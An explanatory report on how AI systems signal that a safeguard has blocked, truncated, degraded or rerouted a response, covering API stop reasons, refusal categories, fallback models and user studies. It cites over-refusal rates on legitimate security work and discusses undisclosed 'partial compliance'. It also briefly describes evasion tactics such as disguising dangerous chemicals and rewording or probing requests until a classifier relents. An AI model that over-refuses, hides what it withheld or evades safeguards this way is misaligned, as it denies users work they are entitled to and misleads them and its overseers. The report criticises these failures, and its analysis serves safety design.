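# How AI systems tell people and software that a safeguard has stepped in

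## What a safety intervention is and who needs to hear about it

Companies put safeguards around their AI systems to keep them from helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A safety intervention occurs when a safeguard blocks, cuts short, reroutes or weakens an AI system's response. The person who asked, and any program that sent the question for them, then receives something other than the requested answer. The company has to decide whether to send an explanation, a code, a bare error, or a different answer with no sign that a safeguard intervened.

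The choice matters most when the safeguard is wrong. A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks by mistake, and how often this happens depends heavily on who is asking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that its system for blocking weapons-related content refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of ordinary traffic. People whose daily questions resemble an attacker's are refused more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live networks in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the prompts overall and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware. These figures count vague answers without usable detail as refusals. The models are now old, but the problem persists. Anthropic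 advises users of its newer Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models to expect the system to hand many routine cybersecurity tasks to another model.

### The path of a request

A question passes through several pieces of software before an answer comes back. The user types it into an application, which may be a website, phone app or company tool. The application adds other material, such as the developer's standing instructions, earlier messages and attached files. It sends all of this to the model's provider through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests of another. The provider may use a safety classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or outputs and can stop a response. An input classifier scores the request. If it lets the request through, the answering model starts to write, and an output classifier scores the model's text. The application receives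 the result and displays it.

A safeguard can act at each of these points, and where it acts determines what is left to show. When an input classifier stops a request, the model has not yet written anything. An output classifier may step in halfway through a sentence that the user is already reading. Both are classifier blocks, which the classifier triggers without any involvement from the answering model. The model can also decline a request itself, because its developer trained it to, and the refusal is then ordinary text. The application can also run its own filter or replace whatever it receives. Google warned developers that a block can leave the user with no response, and observed that most popular chatbots show a canned apology instead.

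Safeguards do not always check input and output separately. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of the exchange, because attackers had persuaded models to disguise dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings" in answers that looked innocent on their own. A lightweight check now screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. When such a system blocks an exchange, there may be no single word that caused the block. The cause may also be something the user didn't write, since the checks also cover memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

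An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Microsoft lets customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, place checks on an agent at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed call to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. One task may therefore go through dozens of checks, most of them on text that no human typed.

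Some safeguards act on a whole account rather than a single request. OpenAI says that an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 first gets an error and a warning email, then loses access to the model if the requests continue. A harmless request may then fail because of a colleague's earlier requests.

With so many points of control, even the developer can struggle to tell which one blocked a call. In *OpenAI Apps Call Tool*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports intermittent failures with the code 403, the standard web code for "forbidden", and a note that the call was blocked for safety reasons. The developer found no such code in the logs of three layers of their company's own infrastructure, and asked whether it came from OpenAI or from one of the company's security checks. Another participant found that a tool call worked with dummy data but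 failed once it contained the price "€170.00".

### One blocked question, seven signals

Suppose a water utility runs an agent that watches its computer network, and the monitoring software finds traces of a known malware family on an office machine. The agent has to find out how the malware behaves, write a detection rule (a pattern the monitoring software can use to recognise the malware elsewhere), install the rule and report to the engineer on duty. It begins by asking a commercial model how this malware survives a reboot and which addresses it contacts. Security firms publish such descriptions, and the utility has a legitimate use for one, but a safeguard misclassifies the question as an attempt to build malware and intervenes.

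What happens next depends on the form of the signal. An *in-model refusal* is a refusal the model writes as ordinary text. A *policy code* is a documented, machine-readable value that lets a program detect that a safeguard acted and, often, identify the policy area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a code that arrives inside a successful response, with the category "cyber", while OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code "cyber_policy". A *generic error* is a failure message that does not identify a safeguard as the cause.

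The remaining forms deliver something that can pass for an answer. An API response normally includes a *stop reason* (some providers call it the finish reason), a field that records why the model stopped generating. In *silent truncation*, a safeguard cuts the output short or empties it, but the stop reason still indicates a normal completion. In *silent degradation*, the provider deliberately makes the answer worse without telling the user. *Fallback* means sending a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. The provider may or may not disclose the switch.

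| Form | What the engineer sees | What the agent's program receives |
|---|---|---|
| In-model refusal | "I can't help with malware," perhaps with a reason | Ordinary text with a normal stop reason |
| Policy code | Whatever notice the application's developer wrote for this code | A documented value, such as "cyber" |
| Generic error | "Something went wrong. Try again later." | An error that an overloaded server could also cause |
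| Silent truncation | Half a description, or an empty box | Short or empty text with a normal stop reason |
| Silent degradation | A fluent description that lacks the useful details | Full-length text with a normal stop reason |
| Announced fallback | An answer, with a notice that another model wrote it | An answer, the other model's name and a marker of the switch |
| Unannounced fallback | An answer, apparently from the usual model | An answer with no sign of the switch |

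In the first three rows, the engineer at least knows that the description is missing. Silent degradation is the worst case for the utility, because the agent can turn a poor description into a poor rule, install it and report success. The malware then spreads while everyone believes the rule is working.

One product can use several of these forms. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three on the same API: a special stop reason when a classifier intervenes, an error code when the input fails a validation check, and plain text when the model itself declines. A developer who tests for only one will miss the other two.

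### Five readers of the same signal

The end user, here the engineer, wants to know whether to reword the question, wait, or call someone. User studies cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that people generally prefer refusals that give reasons and alternatives to bare denials. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses from an AI system. Adding a reason raised satisfaction with refusals when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. The participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. These refusals were for missing or conflicting information, and the results may not carry over to safety refusals, which may feel more like an accusation. The preference for false answers is still a reason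 not to judge signals by user satisfaction alone, because a degraded answer that nobody notices could score higher than a block the user is told about.

The application developer has to write code that reacts to the block, and that code shouldn't rely on the wording of a message, because wording changes. Google therefore requires its own APIs to include a machine-readable identifier wherever a program must act on a particular aspect of an error. The developer also decides what the end user reads. A precise code from the provider doesn't help the engineer if the application replaces it with "Something went wrong".

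The agent depends on the same codes, and no human is there to notice if something looks odd. If it receives a refusal written as ordinary prose, a badly built agent may save that text as its research on the malware and move on to the next step.

An auditor arrives later, perhaps months later, to find out why the utility failed to contain the infection. The message on the screen is gone by then, so the auditor needs a lasting record and has little use for advice on rephrasing.

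The fifth reader is the person trying to evade the safeguard, who wants to learn how this malware works in order to use it. The evader and the engineer can send the same words. The false positive happened because the safeguard could not tell them apart, so the provider cannot, at that moment, send a frank message to the engineer and a guarded one to the evader. Providers can partly avoid this problem by checking people in advance. Both OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give vetted security professionals wider access.

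Older fields of computing deal with the conflict by splitting the message among its readers. *Problem Details for HTTP APIs*, by Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, sets out a standard error format for the web with separate fields for different readers. Software acts on the "type", the "detail" helps the client correct the problem, and the "instance" identifies the single occurrence for support staff or investigators. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, calls for error messages that permit correction without revealing anything exploitable and are shown only to defined roles. AI providers can borrow both ideas, but neither fully resolves the conflict, because someone trying to evade a safeguard can open a developer account and read the developer's version of the message.

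### Four questions to ask of any signal

*What can a wrongly blocked person do next?* Recourse can mean rephrasing, appealing, proving eligibility or going elsewhere. A good signal would show the engineer that a safeguard acted and point to a route that has a fair chance of working before the malware spreads. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users to narrow the request to a defensive purpose and leave out unnecessary exploit details, but warns that rewording is not guaranteed to work. Such advice is useful because people's own guesses, such as explaining that the utility is defending itself, can backfire. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8 percent of prompts containing such a statement of authority, against 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed the statement from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7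 percent. Current models may react differently, but a user can't tell from a bare denial. The route also needs to be fast, because a support ticket that may restore access next week doesn't help the engineer tonight.

*Can an agent recover?* The program should be able to recognise the intervention from a documented value, without interpreting prose, and to distinguish it from an outage. After an outage, it makes sense to wait and send the same request again. After a block, the same request will probably fail again, so a well-built agent would try a permitted alternative or leave the step open and wake the engineer. Campbell and colleagues fear that an agent will instead fail silently and report the task as complete, but they base this on single exchanges between people and models and did not test any agents. They also assume that an agent cannot rephrase a request. Many now can, but an agent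 that keeps rewording a blocked question until one version gets through is behaving just like someone trying to evade the safeguard.

An evader can probe a safeguard by sending many requests and learning from the responses where it draws its line. Any visible block helps, because it shows that one wording failed and the evader can try another. A good signal reveals little more than that. The name of a broad policy area probably meets this test, since someone asking about malware can already guess that a cybersecurity rule was responsible. A numerical score would not, because the evader could change one phrase at a time and watch the score fall. Silent degradation reveals the least, but it leaves the engineer unaware that a safeguard has stepped in. NIST and Nottingham et al. both warn against revealing too much in error messages, but the leaks they describe are of internal software details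 and private data, so their warnings apply to a classifier's threshold only by analogy.

An audit trail is a record that lets someone establish later what was blocked, by what, when and why. NIST says an audit record must establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. For the utility, a good entry would show that at 02:14 the provider's classifier stopped a request from the malware agent under the cybersecurity category, and that the agent wrote no rule. The provider and the utility each hold part of this information, so they need a shared identifier to match their records. To look into a mistaken block, OpenAI's support staff ask for the request ID, the exact safety message, the model, and the date, time and time zone. An engineer who saw only a generic error could supply the time but no safety message. If the service had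 silently degraded its response instead, the engineer would have no reason to contact support. Keeping more information also puts privacy at risk. NIST cautions that audit records can expose private information about individuals, and a log of blocked prompts would contain whatever people had typed.

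## Refusals written by the model: OpenAI's safe completions and experiments on wording

A model learns to refuse late in its training, when it can produce fluent text. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a workshop paper from 2024, traces refusals mainly to two steps. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train the model on sample requests paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds that human raters preferred.

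OpenAI adds its written policies to this process. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its o1 and o3 models. The developers attached the relevant safety policy to a risky prompt, and a reasoning model consulted it before answering. A second model discarded unsafe answers. OpenAI then removed the policy text from the prompt and trained on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that the finished model applies the policy without being shown it. Further training rewarded correct decisions about when to refuse.

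A small change of wording can change how a model trained this way judges a request. Yuan and colleagues show o3's responses to two requests for the same electrical details, which are needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the request read like an engineering calculation, o3 answered in full. When it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen", o3 replied only that it was sorry and couldn't help. Someone trying to evade the safeguard can keep rewording the request until it works, while an honest user has no hint that rewording would help.

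In the refused case, o3 had identified in its internal reasoning the rule about instructions for weapons, but it left the rule out of its reply. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, users and developers do not see such reasoning, except possibly in summary. An auditor at the water utility would therefore find a one-line apology in the logs but not the rule behind it.

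### Why software misses a refusal

In August 2024 a developer posted an API response on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *The refusal in the API is always null*. The test prompt asked how to build a bomb, and GPT-4o mini replied, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The stop reason was "stop", the value for a normal completion, and only the text of the reply distinguished the response from a successful answer.

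Programs can't reliably detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, because refusals vary too much. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, a paper from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, describes responses ranging from "I cannot assist with this", through an admission of inability, to a mere disclaimer. A search for "I'm sorry" would miss the disclaimer and would also flag a letter of apology that a user had asked the model to draft.

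Researchers often use another model to identify refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, used GPT-4o to sort the responses of nine models into types of refusal and compliance. An agent's developer could do the same at every step, but this would add delay, and the second model can also be wrong. The auditor has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because counting last year's refusals requires classifying all the written responses from that year.

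### OpenAI's refusal field

OpenAI gives developers a machine-readable sign of a refusal in one situation, when they use its Structured Outputs feature. This feature makes a model answer in JSON, a text format with named fields, following a schema the developer supplies. The utility's agent might require two fields, one for how the malware survives a reboot and one for the addresses it contacts. A refusal does not fit that schema, so OpenAI puts it in a separate field called "refusal".

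The following program ignores that field:

```python
message = completion.choices[0].message
facts = json.loads(message.content)
install_rule(facts["persistence"], facts["addresses"])
```

It works until the model refuses. There is then no valid JSON to read, and the second line fails with an error about missing or malformed data. The engineer may spend the night looking for a bug in the parser. A developer who catches such errors by sending the request again has made things worse, since the agent now repeats a question the model has already declined. The repair is a single check:

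```python
if message.refusal:
    leave_step_open(message.refusal)
else:
    facts = json.loads(message.content)
    install_rule(facts["persistence"], facts["addresses"])
```

Developers can easily forget to check the refusal field. One of the sample programs in OpenAI's own guide reads the content without checking that field, and if the content is empty, it reports only that the response "did not contain JSON output". Other samples in the guide do check the field. They also test whether the answer ran out of space or a content filter interrupted it, each of which has its own stop reason.

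Even when the program checks the field, it finds only a sentence written by the model, with no policy area that software could act on. The agent can tell that the model refused but gets little information about which alternative to try. The field can also be empty when a person would say that the model had refused. It was null in the forum example, and other participants explained that it mattered only when the developer had asked for JSON. Many applications ask for ordinary text, so their developers cannot assume that an empty field means the model answered.

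A refusal might also be returned as output that fits the schema. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model what to do when the input cannot produce a valid result, such as returning empty values or a set sentence. A model could also return empty values to refuse a request, and the program would receive well-formed JSON with no content. OpenAI also warns that a model may invent content to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it.

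Another participant in the thread tried to trigger the field with an invented article on bomb-making. The model summarised the article as JSON, and the field stayed empty because the model had not refused. Developers testing how their program handles refusals therefore can't rely on an alarming prompt to produce one, and need to feed the program a made-up response with the field filled in.

### From refusing to safe completions

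OpenAI changed its training goal with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under the earlier policy on wrongdoing, a model refused outright if a prompt requested instructions for harm or came too close to doing so. The new criterion is whether the response would make harmful action materially easier. The model may explain in general terms how car thieves work, but may not give a usable procedure. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should decline to give even the general account.

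Training now offers the model three kinds of response. It can answer directly when the request is harmless. It can give a *safe completion*, which keeps to high-level guidance and leaves out operational detail. Or it can refuse, with a brief reason and some constructive alternatives. Yuan and colleagues then reinforce good choices with a reward that multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

*reward = helpfulness × safety*

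Suppose the engineer's question about malware produces three candidate answers, with scores invented here for illustration. One contains working malicious code and scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare apology scores perhaps 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A description of the malware's behaviour without the code might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. Because the two scores are multiplied, an answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer gets little.

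The researchers compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. One comparison used a pair of experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The other was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. An automated grader labelled each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe completions made answers to ambiguous, dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on other prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about wrongdoing. Helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and most for malicious ones, by more than one point. One point on the helpfulness scale separates a hard refusal from a reply that offers some safety education but doesn't help with the stated task. In the other pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than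 o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated grades. For each of 2,000 prompts, three to five reviewers judged a pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe in the controlled comparison, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent, with the rest tied. This is decent evidence that partial answers are better than refusals for a reader who compares the two. However, the reviewers did not have to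 use the answers for anything, and they saw two side by side, whereas a user sees only one and may not realise that a fuller answer was possible.

### Whether a partial answer admits what is missing

Yuan and colleagues print a GPT-5 answer to the pyrotechnics question that handles this well, because a licensed pyrotechnician reading it would know what was missing and where to get it. The model writes that it can't supply currents, battery types, wire lengths, circuit resistances or misfire probabilities, because such guidance could enable harm. It then points to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offers to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

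The reward does not guarantee this openness. Its helpfulness score is high if a response does well on either a direct component, for carrying out the task, or an indirect one, for alternatives and for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". A partial answer that carries out much of the task can therefore earn a good reward without mentioning what it left out. The tests don't show how often this happens. The automated grades cover safety, helpfulness and severity of harm, and the reviewers judged safety, helpfulness and the balance between them, but neither recorded whether an answer disclosed its omissions.

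If the model writes "I've described how this family behaves but left out the code that keeps it running after a reboot", the utility's engineer can get that code from a security firm. Without the second half of that sentence, nobody at the utility would know to look for it. The two responses would get the same safety score, and a grader who didn't know the subject might also give them the same helpfulness score.

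An evader will find the undisclosed version somewhat harder to learn from. Someone who doesn't know the subject may spend time on an answer that can't work. But an evader who asked for a wire length and didn't get one can see that it is missing. The concealment works best against people who don't know what a complete answer looks like, including honest beginners.

A model can refuse openly and still give partial help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that steers a model's internal activity while it writes. The method is meant to keep the model's usual refusals and add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

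### What people prefer

Zheng and colleagues tested how users react to these choices by having 480 people in the United States each judge eight exchanges with a chatbot, for 3,840 judgments in all. Each question came with an innocent or malicious motive, which the participant was asked to adopt. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book or from someone who wanted to offend people. The chatbot's answer followed one of five strategies, and participants rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and transparency.

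| Strategy | What the participant reads | Does it admit to withholding help? | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | Yes | Worst |
| Explanation | A refusal with a reason | Yes | In between, slightly ahead of redirection |
| Redirection | A refusal with a related, safer offer | Yes | In between |
| Partial compliance | General information without usable detail | No | Best of the four refusal strategies |
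| Full compliance | A complete answer | Nothing withheld | Best overall |

Partial compliance lowered every positive measure less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The researchers recommend it as a design philosophy, and safe completions seem to apply the same idea. But they define partial compliance as a response that seems cooperative, is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and doesn't state that it is a refusal. A provider that trained its model to answer this way would be practising silent degradation. Transparency was one of the positive measures, so participants rated a reply that hid its refusal as more transparent than one that stated it.

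These ratings are therefore poor evidence that people are better off with a vague answer. The participants were playing a part and had no use for the information, so a useless answer did them no harm, and they could not discover later that something was missing. People assigned a malicious motive also reacted worse to being refused than people assigned an innocent one, but that is not a good reason to refuse them less. The researchers list the single-turn format and uncertainty about the role-playing among their limitations. The experiment does give good reason to avoid the bare "I can't answer that", which was rated lowest and is also the least informative.

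An earlier study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. It examined denials caused by a model's technical limits as well as by policy, and found that people considered brief, unexplained denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones. Zheng and colleagues adapted their first three strategies from this study.

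Giving a reason for a refusal helps less when refusals are more frequent. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when two of the 18 responses were refusals. When four were, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. These were not safety refusals, and each reason was a single clause. But even 1.91 is a low score, and better wording seems unlikely to make up for refusing honest users every few questions. The refusals also did not lead participants to judge the system's other answers more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

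### What helps them act

A refusal can be polite, truthful and well explained and still leave the reader stuck. Arunkumar V (2026) measured this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* for a different kind of refusal, in which fixed rules deny an application and a language model explains the denial. The tests covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid, along with systems that control access to software.

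In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact disqualifies the family. A model's explanation of the denial is correct but mentions only the assets. The family reduces its assets, applies again and is denied again because it still owns the home.

The paper defines a *reason* as a minimal set of facts that is enough to force a denial. An explanation gives recourse if changing some of the facts it cites, while keeping the request the same, could turn the denial into an approval. This is true exactly when the cited facts include at least one from every reason. The family's denial had two reasons with no fact in common, so an explanation that cited only one of them could not give recourse.

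Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. When a denial had several reasons, 37 percent of the explanations that gave a complete and true reason would still have left the applicant denied after acting on them. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was close to useless for finding these failures, but a strong model could find them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The most capable models gave recourse in 92 to 99 percent of denials with several reasons. Telling models to list every applicable rule improved all the open models that had room to improve.

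Safety refusals are similar, because several safeguards can block one request. The engineer's model may reply that the question sounds like a request to write malware. Even if that explanation is accurate and the engineer rewords the question so that the model accepts it, a classifier may block the new version for reasons the model had no access to.

The comparison with eligibility rules is limited because those rules have exact conditions that a program can check, whereas a model's judgement of a prompt does not. A provider would have to test its refusals by taking legitimate requests that a safeguard had blocked, revising them as the refusal advised, sending them again and counting how many get through. The same test with malicious requests would show how much the advice helps people get around the safeguard. Satisfaction scores don't measure how often the advice gets either kind of request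 through.

### What the two companies have promised

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This value should rule out a silent partial answer, because a model that removes the operational details and presents the rest as complete is not being truthful about what it did. As described, the value does not require the model to explain itself.

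The 2025 version was more specific in telling the model to be explicit when an instruction "cannot be fulfilled", provided that this revealed no privileged information. The passage deals with instructions beyond the model's abilities, and covers deliberate withholding only on a generous reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in philosophy and practice. But OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance, which probably leaves the phrasing of a refusal more to the model's judgement.

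OpenAI explains its models' refusals largely by publishing the rules behind them. In the 2025 Spec, it promised ChatGPT users transparency about the "important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, and named the Spec as the main way of providing it. The promise belongs to a set of red-line principles that Mowshowitz reports as unchanged in 2026. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition, OpenAI said it intended that edition to cover every reason for its models to refuse. A determined user can therefore look up the rules, but must guess which one applied. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but does not require it, so the engineer, who reaches the model through another company's software, has a weaker promise than a ChatGPT user.

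Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude may help with part of a task but should be open about declining the rest. Handing over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise counts as a form of dishonesty. Claude does not always have to give its reasons, but it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can seek help elsewhere. Businesses that build on Claude cannot stop it from telling users this.

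That is a firmer commitment to recourse than OpenAI's, since it protects the fact the engineer most needs. But Anthropic wrote it for the model, which has other safeguards around it. The company later weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling the user.

### Lectures and leaks

Neither company goes as far as requiring a reason in every refusal, and there are two reasonable arguments for this. One is that explanations turn into moralising. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to raise the moral stakes, even though they open apologetically. The engineer has no use for a paragraph on the ethics of malware, and might fairly take offence at it. This is a reason to leave out the moral judgement, as in "I've left out the working code", which describes the answer without commenting on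 the person who asked.

The other argument is that explaining a refusal shows people who want to evade the safeguard where the line is. How much it shows them depends on the detail given. Naming a broad policy area reveals little, and listing withheld items that the user asked for by name reveals little more, as with GPT-5's list of currents and wire lengths. The risk grows when the model mentions something the user had not thought of. A novice who reads that a purification step was omitted learns that purification matters. In such cases the model can say that it has left out laboratory procedure without naming any step. A biologist with a legitimate project would still know that the answer was incomplete.

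## Claude's API: a refusal returned as a successful response

When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request, the API returns fixed fields that a program can check, which a refusal written by the model lacks. Suppose the utility's agent asks Claude Fable 5 how the malware survives a reboot, and a classifier stops the question before the model has written anything. The response would look like this, shortened from an example in Anthropic's documentation:

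```json
{
  "model": "claude-fable-5",
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "explanation": "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm.",
    "category": "cyber"
  }
}
```

The response arrives with the HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for success. The content is empty, and the stop reason is "refusal", where a finished answer would have "end_turn". The details hold a category, which identifies the policy area, and an explanation in plain English. There are five named categories:

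| Category | What the request could involve | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Malware, exploits and other cyber harm | No |
| "bio" | Dangerous laboratory methods and other biological harm | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | Building AI models that compete with Anthropic's | Yes |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Copying the model's internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| "general_harms" | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

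Anthropic notes that harmless work can also trigger the "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" and "general_harms" blocks. Fortune (2026) reported that the "frontier_llm" blocks became visible only in June 2026, after AI researchers objected to a hidden version.

Some refusals fit none of the five categories. The category and the explanation are then both null, meaning empty, and Anthropic describes this as a normal and permanent result. The engineer would know that a safeguard had acted but not which policy caused the refusal.

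### Which field a program should rely on

Anthropic tells developers to base their program's decisions on the stop reason, not the category. A program that looked for "cyber" would miss every refusal with a null category, as well as any new categories. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company first documented the details on 28 May 2026, with "cyber" and "bio" as the only named values. Anthropic has since added three more, which a program written to recognise only those two would miss.

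The explanation is even less suitable for software. Anthropic asks developers to display it but never to search it, because the wording can change. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) contains a different sentence for a "cyber" block that mentions the Usage Policy. A program that searched for "Usage Policy" would fail to match the current example.

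The rule has an exception in Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for the customer. A blocked turn there can carry the normal stop reason "end_turn", so the program also has to check the type recorded in the details. Developers still need a separate check for refusals that the model writes itself, which Anthropic's current guide to streaming refusals lists as ordinary text.

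For the first year, developers had only the stop reason. Anthropic introduced it in May 2025 with the Claude 4 models, and Zed (2025), the maker of a code editor, added handling for it in a release dated 23 May. Anthropic warned in its documentation at the time, "No additional refusal message is included," and left developers to write their own. It also supplied a test prompt that set off a refusal, so developers could check their handling without inventing a dangerous question. The warning was still in Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* in May 2026, shortly before the company documented the categories.

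A bare stop reason was hard to act on because the cause could be obscure. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains that git commit hashes, the long strings that identify versions of code, could trigger filters meant for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier can mistake such strings for an attempt to disguise a message. A developer who pasted in a commit hash got the same one-word signal as someone asking about nerve agents. A category would at least have shown the developer that the block was unrelated to the real subject of the request.

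### The trouble with calling it a success

People who run web services usually monitor the error rate, which doesn't count a refusal returned with status 200. The utility's dashboard could show no errors on a night when a classifier stopped every question about malware. The same problem affects batches, in which a developer submits many requests for later processing. Anthropic marks a blocked item as "succeeded", so a developer who counts successes will overcount the answers.

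Developers' own code can also hide a refusal. One sample program in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* collects a long answer in pieces. It asks the model to continue whenever the stop reason shows that the answer ran out of room, and for any other stop reason it returns the text collected so far. If a classifier blocked the second piece, the program would return the first as the complete answer. The user would get a silently truncated answer even though the API had reported the block correctly. Another sample in the same guide handles refusals separately.

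Anthropic justifies status 200 by distinguishing errors from stop reasons. An error means that the service failed to process the request, while a stop reason indicates why the model stopped after the service had processed it. A block by a classifier is not an error because the classifier worked as intended. This helps an agent tell a block from an outage, since an overload or an exceeded rate limit still produces an error.

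Streaming is also a technical reason to return a refusal as a successful response. When an API streams an answer, it sends the status code before the first word, so a classifier that intervenes halfway through can't change the code. A stop reason comes at the end, so it works for both early and late refusals.

These arguments don't rule out returning an error when a block occurs before any output. A program can identify OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error just as easily, and existing dashboards would count it. The choice depends partly on which programming mistake to guard against. A carelessly written program may retry needlessly after an error, but it may also treat an empty response with status 200 as a result and carry on. The second mistake is more dangerous for the utility because nobody gets an alarm.

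Anthropic suggests that developers track refusals separately by logging one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model, then setting an alert on the difference between the two counts. This difference is roughly the number of blocked requests that never got an answer.

### Handing the request to another model

A developer can have the API retry a blocked request on another Claude model within the same call. This server-side fallback is off until the developer adds a "fallbacks" setting to the request. The setting can take two forms.

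The simpler setting is "default", which Anthropic introduced on 24 July 2026. With this setting, the API chooses a model according to the category of the refusal, so the developer doesn't have to keep up with changes in which models Anthropic recommends. Anthropic's own apps currently send blocked Fable 5 requests about biology to Opus 5 and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

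Alternatively, the developer can name up to three models, which must come from Anthropic's list of permitted substitutes for the requested model, and the API tries them in order. The utility might prefer this if it had already tested how well Opus 4.8 writes detection rules and didn't want an untested model to take over.

Fallback doesn't guarantee an answer. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for "reasoning_extraction" refusals, so in default mode the developer still receives the refusal. If every model in the chain declines, the developer receives the last refusal. If the substitute is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the earlier refusal and may recommend a model to try directly. An overload of the requested model never triggers fallback, so a switch to another model always means that a classifier acted.

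When a substitute model answers, the response records the switch in three places. The "model" field identifies the model that answered. A "fallback" block in the content marks where one model took over from another and includes both models' names and the category of the refusal. The usage record lists every attempt with its token counts (tokens are the word fragments providers use to measure text).

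The fallback setting applies to one request at a time. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. The same is true of subagents, which handle parts of a task for a main agent. If the utility's agent used a subagent to study the malware, the subagent's requests would need their own fallback setting, even if the main agent already had it.

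### Later turns and interrupted answers

After a conversation falls back to a substitute model, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, provided that they also have the fallback setting. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids running a model that would probably refuse again, since the blocked question is still in the conversation history. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash (a short code computed from the earlier messages) rather than the messages themselves.

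These later turns have no fallback block because no model declined them. A program that looked only for the block would wrongly attribute the rest of the conversation to Fable 5. The usage record is more reliable because it labels the substitute's attempt "fallback_message" and contains no entry for the requested model.

Sticky routing can affect work that no classifier would have blocked. If the agent's first question about malware sends the conversation to Opus 4.8, that model may also write the detection rule and the report to the engineer. An auditor who notices a drop in the report's quality would have to go back to the first switched turn to learn which category triggered the switch. People who test models also need records of these switches, and UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has added support for Claude's fallbacks to its evaluation software.

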